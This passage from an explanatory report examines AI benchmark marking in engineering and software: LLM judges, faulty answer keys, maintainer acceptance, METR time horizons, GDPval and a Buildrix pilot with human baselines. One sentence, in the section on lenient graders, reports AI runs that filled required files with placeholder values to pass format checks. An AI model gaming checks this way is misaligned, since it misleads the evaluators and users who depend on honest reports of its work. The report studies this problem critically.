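EngiWorld, the benchmark based on professional software, also has much higher average marks than success rates. The best model averaged 44.7 out of 100, but according to the *EngiWorld* paper, only 3.6% of runs succeeded on tasks that required several programs to work together. The 3.6% figure covers all seven models and only those tasks, so partial credit explains only some of the difference.

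### Language models as judges

Programs check most of the constraints in PLE's co-authored tasks. A judge model reads the deliverables for the expert-authored tasks and marks all 941 rubric items. It also marks a few items about written explanations in twelve of the other tasks. The judge is Claude Opus 5.5, which is also the top-ranked contestant.

To test the judge, Han and colleagues had three models re-mark all 1,159 of Claude Opus 5.5's runs that had needed a judge. When Claude Opus 5.5 marked them again, 98.7% of its verdicts were the same and the average score did not change. Claude Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon agreed with this second marking on 95.8% and 95.5% of the items. Both were more lenient, raising the re-marked scores by 3.3 and 1.3 points, or 2.1 and 0.9 points when averaged over the whole benchmark. All the judges ranked the Claude Code harness first.

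They also looked for self-preference, the tendency of a judge model to favour its own work. When Gemini 4 Argon replaced Claude Opus 5.5 as judge, Gemini's score on the 44 rubric-marked tasks rose by 3.6 points and Claude's by 1.3. The 2.3-point difference is the combined self-preference of the two judges. It could come from either model or both, and a judge from a third company would help to separate their contributions.

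This bias is too small to change the order of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Spread over all 85 tasks, it comes to about 1.2 points, and Claude Opus 5.5 leads by 7.4. Claude Opus 5.5's lead over OpenAI's GPT 6 Astra is less secure, because it is only 2.3 points and the paper does not show how GPT 6 Astra scores under a different judge.

Judges that agree with each other could still all be wrong. If a rubric contains an incorrect subtotal, every judge that follows it will reject the correct one. Language models may also miss the same mistakes, and might all accept a calculation that reaches the right number through the wrong clause of a code. To measure the judges' errors, engineers would have to mark a sample of the deliverables without seeing the judges' verdicts. Han and colleagues report no check of this kind.

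### When the question or the answer key is wrong

A recent audit in physics shows how much faulty marking can distort a score. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to review questions from six benchmarks. On four of them, the reviewers examined 250 questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed. They blamed a flawed question or reference answer in 143 cases, the grader in 95 and the model itself in only 12.

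Some of the faults are easy to see. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of *P*/(3√6) because the reference answer was written in the equivalent form √6*P*/18. Another question asked for a ratio of two nonnegative quantities, but its reference answer was −√2. The correct answer was 2 − √2, and the question's writer had made an arithmetic mistake in the last line.

GPT-5.6-Sol's score on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test that academic experts wrote, rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after auditors removed 86 of the 202 questions as faulty and tested the model again on the remaining 116. Its average score was equivalent to about 96 correct answers out of 202 before the audit and about 91 out of 116 afterwards, so nearly all of the increase comes from the smaller number of questions.

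Removing faulty questions is reasonable, because failing one is not evidence of weakness. However, the auditors looked for faults only among the 98 questions that the model had failed in a separate run, so any faulty questions among the 104 it had passed stayed in the test. This probably matters little here, since the score would be about 77% if ten of those were faulty and the auditors had removed them too.

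The reviewers' judgement is another source of uncertainty. Two physicists independently reviewed 84 of the 98 failed questions and disagreed on 24. In 13 of those cases they disagreed about whether the question or the model was at fault, and a third reviewer decided. Even if all 13 decisions had gone against the model, its score would have been about 71%, still far above 47.3%. The reviewers also saw an AI system's assessment before they decided, which may have influenced them.

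The results on CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems about the theory of solids and liquids, are more convincing because experts reviewed every problem, whether or not the model had solved it. They repaired 29 and removed one, and GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. The repairs corrected answers or added assumptions needed for a unique answer. Added assumptions can make a problem easier, which may explain part of the rise. Even so, the rise is large for a test that kept 49 of its 50 problems.

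On CritPt, a collection of research-level problems, the grading seems to have affected the score more than the questions did. The model's published score was 32.3% on 70 problems. When Ansari and colleagues graded 56 of those problems with their own reference answers and judge, the model scored 82.6%, before they had changed the wording of any problem.

The audit does not justify adding 30 points to an engineering score. The physics questions have one correct final answer, whereas a simulation can accept any design that works, and engineers reviewed every PLE task before its release. But some PLE rubric items also require one exact answer. The surety-broker task requires a subtotal that is correct to the cent, so an ambiguous pricing rule could make a competent memo fail. The top configuration scored zero on two PLE tasks in every run. These tasks may be very hard, but a tester should first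 check them for faults.

An audit of failures also cannot find bad work that a grader accepted, and accepting bad work is often the more dangerous mistake in engineering. *Buildrix* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which nine runs filled the required files with placeholder values, passed the format checks and scored 50 out of 100.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks, and estimated that about 30% of its 731 public tasks were broken. Some tests rejected sound work because they required details that the brief never mentioned. Others covered so little of the requested feature that incomplete work could pass. For 9.4% of the tasks, human reviewers chose this second fault more often than any other, while a review that relied mainly on AI agents found it in 4.1%. This suggests that lenient tests are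 hard to detect automatically. Models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%, but only about 70% of the tasks were sound, so some of those passes must have come on broken tasks.

### Passing the tests and being accepted

In a software project, a maintainer, who looks after the code, reviews each proposed change (a pull request, or PR) and decides whether to merge it. This decision resembles an engineer's approval of a design. Because projects record these decisions, researchers can compare automated scores with the judgement of people who would have to maintain the resulting code.

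In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared test results with maintainers' judgements. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses a project's tests to check whether a change fixes a reported problem. Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They would have refused roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, for reasons including poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program and, in some cases, failure to fix the original problem.

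That estimate already allows for inconsistent reviewing. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 points lower with maintainers than on the automated tests. The tests rarely rejected valid work. When maintainers reviewed failed changes for 27 problems, they found only one where this had happened.

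The models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, so the gap may have changed since. They also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer can usually respond to a reviewer's comments. Some of the rejected work might have needed only a short correction.

Cognition, the company behind the coding assistant Devin, built a benchmark around what maintainers accept. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how maintainers divide the marking criteria into blockers, which would stop them from merging a change, and less serious matters such as readability. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. Under this rule, a design that failed one hard constraint out of 30 would score zero instead of the 0.39 it earns under PLE's formula.

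Blockers can include faults that no user would notice. One task asks for a function that handles all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and sent the other lines directly to the error output. The warning looks the same on the screen, but if somebody later changes where the function sends its text, only the first line will go to the new place. Similarly, if someone enters a voltage drop in an engineering workbook as a fixed number instead of a formula, the value is correct today but will be wrong after the client adds equipment.

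Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 45.5%, down from 54.6% on version 1.1, and GPT-6 Astra scores 42.8%, down from 53.3%. These drops come from changes to the benchmark, but several features changed together, so the scores do not show how much is due to stricter marking. Some of the new criteria concern thoroughness. For example, a model that fixes a bug in one part of a program should also fix the same bug in a similar part, even if the brief mentions only the first. Similarly, an engineer who finds that a cable is too small because of a wrong temperature assumption would be expected to check the other cables that depend on that assumption.

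FrontierCode's task writers also test their own graders. Each writer submits a deliberately wrong solution to see whether it passes, and a valid but unusual one to see whether it fails. They then write four solutions of different quality and check that the scores differ accordingly. Writers of engineering tests could do the same with little effort. For example, if they submitted the slender rod to the stress simulation, they would discover the missing buckling check before testing any model.

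A maintainer's approval is not a perfect standard either. In 80% of the FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because Cognition often found subtle faults in the originals. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged changes that coding agents wrote to make software faster. Only 18 met the study's standard for a real improvement, while nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests supplied with the change also passed on the old code, so they could not have shown that the change worked.

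Some problems appear only after the review. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged changes by AI agents and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human changes in the same projects. If 10% of the human changes needed a fix, about 15% of the agents' changes would. The agents may have received different kinds of work, so the difference may not measure their skill. This kind of evidence takes much longer to collect for buildings, because a fault in a drainage design may not show until the first severe storm.

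## Who the human baseline is and how it is measured

A human baseline is the measured result of people doing the same tasks as the assistant. It can be a score, a success rate, a time or a finished deliverable. PLE has no human baseline, although Han and colleagues paid practising engineers to write and check its tasks.

People can fall short of full marks on a benchmark. A survey by Jiang and colleagues lists scores of 78% for graduate students on WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, and 92% for human respondents on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants.

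Reference solutions and naive designs can also look like human baselines. A reference solution proves only that the task has a solution. The naive design in PLE's formula may resemble the work of a hurried engineer, but Han and colleagues did not check whether engineers usually do better.

A pass mark, the result that counts as success, can come from a building code or from people's scores. A mark from a building code gives no information about how people perform. RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, uses the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. A good share of the experts whose scores set a mark like this would fail.

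Experts' estimates of how difficult a task is for people can be far off. For the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, annotators estimated how long each repair would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, gave four of the repairs rated at under 15 minutes to contractors who were new to the code. The repairs took them 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The estimates may still have been right for engineers who had spent those few hours with the code.

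### Where baselines come from

The cheapest baseline is the task author's own past work, which the building-engineering benchmark Buildrix uses. The author knew the client and the site, and probably submitted a project that had gone well, so this baseline tends to overstate human performance. But the author was working for a client and had never seen the rubric, so the old deliverable may lack things the rubric requires, which would bias the baseline in the other direction.

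Testers can instead recruit people to make fresh attempts under timed conditions. The testers then know who did the work, which files they had and how many hours they took. But the recruits are new to the project, and no client or employer is waiting for the result. Some will give up on tasks they would have finished at their own jobs. Fresh attempts therefore tend to make people look slower and less reliable than they are at work.

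A competition provides many human results at no cost to the tester. MLE-bench, for example, compares AI systems with the people who entered 75 contests on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. Entrants are self-selected, and they can range from people who submitted one quick attempt to teams that worked for weeks. Beating the median entrant may therefore be easy, but an AI system that beats the winner has outperformed the best of a large group.

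Testers can also put a person's deliverable next to the assistant's and ask experts which is better, without saying who made which. This suits memos and drawings that no program can mark. It gives no separate score for the human, and the experts may favour the tidier document. The comparison also inherits the biases of whatever source the human deliverable came from.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

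Among the benchmarks discussed here, METR's HCAST has the most thorough set of fresh human attempts. It has 189 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, and Jiang and colleagues count 563 timed human attempts. Kwa and colleagues used 97 of the tasks, which take a person from a minute to 30 hours. In one eight-hour task, the solver is given a program that tests trading strategies and has to make it run 30 times faster.

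The people were professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. They worked in the same computing environment as the AI agents, and METR recorded their screens and voices to prevent cheating. They earned a bonus for succeeding and another for finishing faster than other people.

The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* times. For two people who needed one hour and four hours, this gives two hours, whereas the ordinary mean would be two and a half. The geometric mean suits data in which a few people are very slow. If nobody completed a task under test conditions, researchers estimated its length.

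Kwa and colleagues then ran each AI model about eight times on every task and fitted a curve:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, and *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For a model with an *h* of 60 minutes and a *β* of 1, the curve predicts success on 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

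The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works, since models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. It is also an average over very different tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes people is a useful but rough guide to how hard it will be for a model.

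The link between how long a task takes a human and how hard it is for an assistant might be even looser in engineering, because human time depends so much on tools. An engineer with good software may size 32 cables in an hour, while one with a calculator and a code book may need a day, but the task is equally hard for the assistant in both cases.

### What happens to the failed attempts

Kwa and colleagues kept 286 successful attempts out of roughly 460. They dropped failures and attempts with other problems, such as the use of forbidden AI tools.

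They did this partly because measuring how a person's chance of success grows with time would have taken many more attempts. Many failures also seemed to have little to do with the task. Some people lacked the right background, and others stopped for no clear reason. The pay scheme made this worse, because a stuck contractor could earn more by guessing quickly and moving on.

Leaving out failed human attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose five engineers would need 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours for the same task, and the tester stops everyone after eight hours. Three of them finish, and the geometric mean of their times is four hours, whereas the mean for all five would have been eight. An assistant that succeeds on half of such tasks gets a horizon of four hours when eight would be fairer. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this bias and expect it to be worst on the longer tasks,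 where often fewer than half of the human attempts succeeded. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* gives the same problem as a reason to distrust the measured times.

Measured in the same way as a model, the people who provided the baseline had a 50% horizon of only about an hour and a half, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. OpenAI's 2025 model o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. The same data therefore support both the claim that o3 had overtaken skilled professionals and the claim that it could not be relied on for a quarter of a working day. Kwa and colleagues consider the human figure artificially low because of the pay scheme. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that imperfect data on how often people succeed are still a better standard than a fixed 50%, which people themselves may not reach on long tasks. That argument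 is reasonable if most of the human failures were real, but the published success rates don't show how many were.

Other errors make tasks look longer than they are. In March, METR (2026) estimated that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. With errors this large, many of the tasks rated longest are probably rated that way because somebody was slow or guessed high. Correcting for this might lower the 50% horizons of the best models by around 30%, but METR could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

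The longest tasks also have the fewest measured human times. In a January update, METR (2026) reported measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The other 26 have estimated times, so the human baseline for these tasks is mostly expert opinion. By May 2026, METR was warning that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, so the baseline was no longer informative about the strongest models.

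### Blind comparison of deliverables

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, covers 44 occupations, including mechanical and industrial engineers. Professionals turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, each with a request and a deliverable. The professionals needed at least four years of experience and had 14 on average. They also had to show a record of recognition, promotion and management, and pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants.

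Experts in the relevant occupation graded a subset of 220 tasks. A grader read the request and the files, compared unlabelled deliverables, and ranked them with a written justification. Each comparison took more than an hour. Each model attempted every task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, giving nine comparisons per task for each model.

The main result is the share of comparisons in which the model's deliverable won or tied. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original study, reached 47.6%. A later *GDPval* poster for a 2026 machine-learning conference reports roughly 74% for the top model.

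The win-tie rate counts ties as wins for the model, so a score of 50%, which the poster calls the parity line, does not mean that the model equals an expert. If two equally good engineers competed and tied in 20% of comparisons, each would win 40% and have a win-tie rate of 60%. Counting each tie as half a win would give both 50%, however many ties there were. The 74% result is still strong, because the model lost only 26% of its comparisons and so won more often than it lost unless nearly half were ties.

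A win means that a grader preferred the model's deliverable to one person's work on that task, not that the model would beat most experts. The human deliverable came from the person who wrote the task, who knew the background but may have done the original work under a deadline. If OpenAI had collected a second professional's deliverable for each task, it could have measured how often one expert beats another, which would have made the 74% much easier to interpret.

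Graders often disagreed. Patwardhan and colleagues score a pair of graders 1 if they give the same verdict, 0 if they prefer opposite deliverables, and 0.5 if only one of them declares a tie. Average agreement was 71%, compared with the 50% expected if both graders tossed coins. When other experts re-rated GPT-5 deliverables that had lost, about 23% of their ratings put the model ahead.

The comparison was not completely blind, because some models have recognisable styles and Grok's outputs occasionally included its name. Appearance also affected the results. A prompt that told GPT-5 to check its work thoroughly, with most of the instructions about formatting, raised its win rate by five percentage points. Clear engineering drawings help the people who build from them, but a grader with an hour may notice a misaligned table sooner than an undersized beam.

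A win rate also treats all losses alike. A firm could tolerate many calculations that were usable but weaker than a human's, because a colleague would improve them, but it could tolerate few catastrophic ones. When raters took a second look at the deliverables on which GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged them usable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic".

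GDPval offers little evidence about engineers. Its 220 tasks include five for each occupation, so a win rate for mechanical engineers rests on five tasks, however many graders look at them. GDPval also leaves out work that needs proprietary software, which excludes much of mechanical engineers' daily work. The models of 2025 did best on tasks of under two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer, but most engineering projects take much longer than two hours.

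### Newer scores without new human results

Recent results on the GDPval tasks are mostly comparisons between models. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranks models with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, and fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600 points. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866. On the usual Elo scale, a 266-point lead means Claude Opus 5.5 would be preferred to the DeepSeek model about 82% of the time. The list has no human ratings, so it can't be used to compare Claude Opus 5.5 with a professional.

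*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) compares AI systems' work with the experts' deliverables, but the judge is a small Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. An AI system gets credit for the full dollar value of a task if it wins or ties. OpenAI had also tried an automatic grader on these tasks. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, not far below the 71% agreement among the experts themselves, but it did worse when grading strong OpenAI models and was itself based on one. A model judge's result may be right, but it is weaker evidence of what a professional would have preferred than a human expert's judgment.

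### Choices that move a baseline

Testers usually recruit whoever applies and passes the screening, which gives them a convenience sample rather than a random sample of the profession. GDPval's professionals were probably well above average for their occupations. A tester who wanted typical engineers could write to licensed engineers chosen at random from a public register, but those who replied would be the ones with spare time and an interest in AI.

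Engineers with more years of experience do not always do better on a test. GDPval's requirement of management experience selects people with good judgement about what a client needs, but it may also select people who have not sized a cable themselves for ten years. A younger engineer who sizes cables every week might be faster and make fewer mistakes.

A human baseline can depend heavily on whether the people tested are specialists in the subject. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, Artificial Analysis gives accuracy as 65% for experts with doctorates and 34% for skilled people from outside the field, even with access to the web. A model that scored 50% would be above the non-specialist baseline but below the expert one. PLE covers electrical, civil, structural and mechanical work, and few engineers are competent in all four. A single engineer who attempted the whole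 set would probably do badly on most of it, while a different specialist for each discipline would produce a much higher baseline.

Familiarity with the project can matter even more. Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors several real repairs from one of METR's own software projects. The project's maintainers had done the same repairs 5 to 18 times faster. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's work still needed changes before it was usable. The contractors often did not know the tools the project relied on.

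The sample was tiny, but the effect was so large that it probably wasn't due to chance. An engineer who has worked on a hospital for two years knows why the spare conduit is there and which drawing is out of date, while an outsider has to work this out from the files. The AI models' success rates on these repairs fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

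Pay and instructions affect how hard people try and what they try to do. HCAST's contractors aimed for a target score and a quick finish, so they had no reason to polish their work. People who are told to produce the best design they can in eight hours will work differently, even on the same task. A baseline for cable schedules would depend on whether the engineers knew that cost counted for 60% of the marks.

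Testers also choose which tasks to keep. Kwa and colleagues wrote 71 very short software tasks and removed those that more than one person had failed, which left 66. This removes confusing tasks but also raises the human success rate, just as filtering out easy tasks lowers an AI model's score.

The human baseline can reasonably be the average engineer's score or the best engineer's score. Taking the best result on each task, however, can produce a score that no engineer achieved. If one engineer scores 90 and 50 on two tasks and another scores 50 and 90, each averages 70, but the best results average 90.

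When a human baseline includes only a few people, a single recruit can change the conclusion. In the invented example below, two groups of four engineers complete the same electrical tasks. Engineer D in the first group is a mechanical engineer who agreed to help, replaced in the second group by a specialist in power distribution.

| Engineer | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 82 |
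| B | 78 | 78 |
| C | 74 | 74 |
| D | 46 | 90 |
| **Mean** | **70** | **81** |
| Median | 76 | 80 |
| Best | 82 | 90 |

An assistant that scores 75 is above the mean of the first group and below the mean of the second, although three of the four people are the same. The median differs much less between the groups than the mean does, so it is the safer summary for a small group. Neither group shows whether the assistant is better than the average engineer, because 75 lies inside the 95% confidence interval for both means. With the usual formula for small samples, that interval is roughly 44 to 96 for the first group and 70 to 92 for the second.

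### What testers should report and what they can afford

Since so many choices matter, readers need to know what they were. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models could help people misuse chemistry and biology, but its requirements for human baselines fit engineering just as well. Testers should report:

- how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the testers recruited them
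- the human results, with a reason if the summary is neither the mean nor the measure used for the AI model
- the conditions of the human test, including the resources people could use, and any differences from the AI test
- if there is no baseline, why a human comparison would be inappropriate or infeasible, together with some other point of reference, such as expert judgement or the scores of earlier models

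PLE partly meets the last requirement, because Han and colleagues report scores for 14 models. They do not explain why they left engineers out, though a paragraph would have been enough. Such omissions are common. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three AI developers' reports against the whole standard and found similar gaps. The developers reported many details inconsistently, and a few details appeared in none of the reports.

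The usual defence is that experts' time is too expensive, and there is a good deal of truth in it. The human attempts behind METR's time horizons, including those on very short tasks, took 2,529 hours. That comes to about $363,000 at $143.61 an hour, which Kwa and colleagues use elsewhere as the cost of a software engineer. Most of the long tasks still had no measured time. More attempts per task would make the estimates more precise, but slowly. On METR's figures, about 80% of the time a single attempt gives a task's length to within a factor of about three. Averaging four attempts would narrow this to about 1.6, and averaging sixteen would narrow it to 1.3.

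If a PLE task takes an engineer 12 hours at $100 an hour (both figures are guesses), having four engineers do each of the 85 tasks would cost $408,000. That is more than the roughly $335,000 that Han and colleagues paid engineers to write and check the tasks.

But a baseline can cover just a sample of the tasks. Four engineers on 20 randomly chosen tasks would cost $96,000 on the same assumptions. Han and colleagues tested 86 combinations of model and harness, each with 255 runs. Half of the combinations cost at least $6.63 per run and eight of them at least $27, so the AI runs must have cost more than $110,000 at list prices. A project with that budget could probably pay for a small human baseline too, perhaps by testing fewer of the weaker models.

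The engineers' attempts would also help find faulty tasks. METR had people complete every task in its set at least once, outside the formal test if necessary, to confirm that each task was possible.

A 20-task baseline would be imprecise. If the gap between the engineers and the assistant varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average gap would be uncertain by about 12 points in either direction, and differences among the engineers would add to that uncertainty. Four specialists who work at a similar level should still be enough to tell whether engineers score around 60% or 90% on PLE.

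## A direct comparison on building engineering projects

Unlike PLE, the benchmark Buildrix has a human result for every task. In a 2026 pilot, Jiang and colleagues gave AI agents eight projects that engineers had already completed, and scored the agents' and engineers' work with the same programs. The agents averaged 78 points out of 100 and the engineers 84. The agents succeeded in 79% of their runs and the engineers in all eight projects. An average agent run took 9 minutes and cost $0.58, while the engineers reported 8 to 160 working hours per project.

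In the pilot's figures, agents do nearly as well as engineers and work roughly 50 to 1,000 times faster. Both comparisons are hard to interpret because of how the pilot arrived at its figures for the engineers.

### Eight projects and 414 runs

Five of the projects are about operating buildings. Two use RC models, which treat a building like an electrical circuit, with resistances for its insulation and capacitances for the heat its walls store. Of the other three, one shifts a building's energy use to different hours, one tests how a building responds when the power grid is under strain, and one trains software to coordinate local energy equipment such as batteries. Outside building operation, one project models a heat pump's cooling performance, one forecasts a building's occupancy for the next day, and one collects weather data.

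The projects mostly involve modelling and programming, which suits AI agents. None requires drawing a plan or routing a duct. The projects come from only four of the eight domains that Buildrix is meant to cover.

The agents were three Claude models in Claude Code and three GPT models in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, each at three levels of reasoning effort. Each of these 18 configurations attempted every task once with each version of the brief: the engineer's initial request, a structured request, and the structured request plus the engineer's advice. One task had no separate initial request, so there were 23 combinations of task and brief, and 414 runs in total. The agents worked without human help and could not see the engineers' results.

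For each task, an AI model wrote a scoring program from the rubric. Jiang and colleagues then ran the program on the engineer's own deliverable and accepted the task only if the program reproduced the engineer's reported results and the deliverable met every pass mark. This check is sensible because it catches programs that reject sound work, but it does not test whether they reject bad work.

The headline figures come from the structured request, on which the models performed as follows.

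| Model | Mean score | Success rate | Minutes per run | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 84 | 88% | 14.5 | $0.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84 | 83% | 10.6 | $0.47 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 76 | 78% | 18.4 | $1.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66 | 62% | 2.5 | $0.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 80 | 83% | 4.6 | $0.29 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74 | 79% | 5.4 | $1.17 |

The pilot is too small to rank the models. Claude Haiku 5.5 surprisingly beats Claude Opus 5.5, which costs almost six times as much per run, but chance could easily explain this, since the success rates correspond to 21 of 24 runs for Haiku and 18 of 23 for Opus. With more reasoning effort, Opus's mean fell from 83 to 68 while Sonnet's rose from 73 to 93. Each of those means covers about eight runs, so a single run that scores 0 instead of 100 lowers the mean by around 12 points.

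### Why the engineers always passed

The engineers' success rate is 100% because the pilot included only projects where the engineer's deliverable met every pass mark. The rate would have been 100% however skilled the engineers were. Projects were not selected by whether the agents passed. If the pilot had kept only the tasks that Claude Haiku 5.5 passed at its lowest reasoning level, that configuration would also have had a 100% success rate.

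The engineers' mean score of 84 also depends partly on how the tasks were marked. The engineer scored 27 on the calibration of an RC model and 56 on the occupancy forecast. Jiang and colleagues explain that the pass marks for these two tasks were close to the engineers' results. To simplify, suppose a model of room temperature earns 0 points if its average error is 1 °C, the pass mark, and 100 points if it has no error. An engineer whose model has an error of 0.73 °C would then score only 27. With a pass mark of 2 °C, the same model would score about 64.

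If eight scores average 84 and two of them are 27 and 56, the other six average about 98. The agents did at least as well as the engineers on the two low-scoring tasks, which also limits what the agents can have scored on the other six.

| Tasks | Engineers' mean | Agents' mean |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 84 | 78 |
| RC calibration and occupancy forecast | 41.5 | Between 41.5 and 100 |
| The other six | About 98 | Between about 71 and 90 |

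The engineers therefore led by at least 8 points on the other six tasks, and possibly by more than 25. The overall gap is smaller, at six points, because it includes two tasks on which the marking gave the engineers low scores for work that passed.

The marking also limited how often the agents could match or beat the engineer. They did so on three of the eight tasks, the third being the heat pump model, where the engineer scored 94.4. On the other five, the engineers' scores average about 99, which a mean over 18 agent runs can match only if almost every run is perfect. The agents did at least as well as the engineer on the three tasks where the engineer's score left much room to do so, so three out of eight is a poor measure of how often an agent's work is better.

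Each project has only one engineer's result, and a second engineer might have produced a very different one. Strachan, Svehla and colleagues (2016), in *Whole model empirical validation on a full-scale building*, gave 21 modelling teams the same detailed description of two nearly identical test houses in Germany. For part of a two-month experiment, the teams predicted the indoor temperatures from the weather and the heating, without seeing the measurements. Several submissions came close to the measurements, but four were obvious outliers, probably because of mistakes in the input. If one of these teams had been picked at random as a benchmark's human baseline, the chance of picking an outlier would have been about one in five.

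The success rate would have depended entirely on the pass mark. If passing had required predicting the temperature to within 1 °C in every room and every period, all 21 teams would have failed, though two came close. A pass mark just above one team's largest error would have given that team a 100% success rate, whether its model was good or bad.

The 21 teams used different simulation programs, which accounts for some of the spread. In *Method for Testing and Classifying the Effect of the Modeler*, Pamela Berkeley removed that difference by having 12 professional modellers use the same program on the same plans of a school office building. Their choices still varied widely, above all in how they represented the heating and cooling systems. Berkeley gave them only three hours to see what people prioritise under pressure, so the differences may be larger than in normal work.

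A senior engineer would not necessarily provide a better baseline. *The building performance gap* (2017) asked 108 building modellers how much each of 21 inputs affects a real building's energy use, and compared their answers with a simulation based on measured data. A quarter of the modellers seemed to do worse than random guessing. Modellers with long experience or higher qualifications did not answer more accurately.

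The contributors to the Buildrix projects may also be unusual. Seven of the eight tasks came from people who described themselves as builders of AI agents. The contributors reported their own working hours and may have counted different things. One may have included the days spent collecting data or learning a program, while another counted only the modelling.

### What a clearer brief adds

The form of the request had the largest effect in the pilot, much larger than the differences between models. Jiang and colleagues compared the initial and structured requests on seven tasks, pairing runs by the same configuration on the same task. Over 125 pairs, the structured request raised the mean score from 27 to 75 and the success rate from 5% to 76%. Every model's score improved, by between 33 points (Claude Opus 5.5) and 62 points (Claude Haiku 5.5).

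Many of the failures on the initial requests had little to do with engineering. An AI grader attributed 101 of the 120 failed runs to unclear requirements. In most of these, the agent had done reasonable work but delivered it in a form that the scoring program could not check. For example, one agent submitted a single combined file instead of seven daily files. On the weather task, all nine Claude runs retrieved the correct data but failed because their files lacked coordinate columns, which the request had not specified. A colleague could have fixed either problem in minutes. The score of 27 therefore understates how well the agents understood the engineering.

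The score of 75 may overstate how much of the engineering they did. To produce the structured requests, an AI reviewer questioned each contributor until every part of the task was clear. About 12% of its 361 questions were about the format of the output, which is mostly clerical. Another 14% were about the data, including which part to use for fitting a model and which for testing it. The largest group, 30%, was about the marking, and the finished request includes the rubric and the pass marks.

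Part of an engineer's job is to decide how accurate a model has to be, and on which data. In the cable example, somebody who already knows the voltage-drop limit, the spare capacity to allow and the weight given to cost has fewer decisions left to make. The Buildrix engineers made such decisions during the original projects and presumably spent some of their reported hours on them, whereas the agents received the decisions with the brief.

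The structured request took the contributors a median of 65 minutes, which Jiang and colleagues point out is short compared with 8 to 160 hours. But it matters for the shorter projects. Adding 65 minutes to a 9-minute run reduces the agents' advantage on an 8-hour project from about 50-fold to between six- and sevenfold, not counting the time needed to check the result. The contributors had also already finished the work, so they knew which data were usable and what accuracy was achievable. An engineer starting a new project might need days to find this out, and would have no earlier result on which to base the pass marks.

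People need clarification too. The 21 teams that modelled the German houses started with a comprehensive specification, but the organisers still had to run an e-mail hotline for questions. After the first round, Strachan and colleagues also found errors in the specification, which left out the heat that an uninsulated ventilation duct drew from the kitchen. The agents in Buildrix could not ask anyone for clarification. An agent that could question the engineer might recover much of the 48-point difference on its own, since the reviewer that asked the 361 questions was also an AI system.

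Jiang and colleagues conclude that the way work is specified limits current agents more than their capability does, but the pilot does not fully separate the two. An experienced engineer given the initial request might have guessed that a weather file needs coordinates, or might have left them out as the agents did. If other engineers also scored around 27 on the initial requests, the low scores would be due to the requests and the strict scoring programs. If they scored 70, the agents would lack engineers' skill at working from an incomplete brief.

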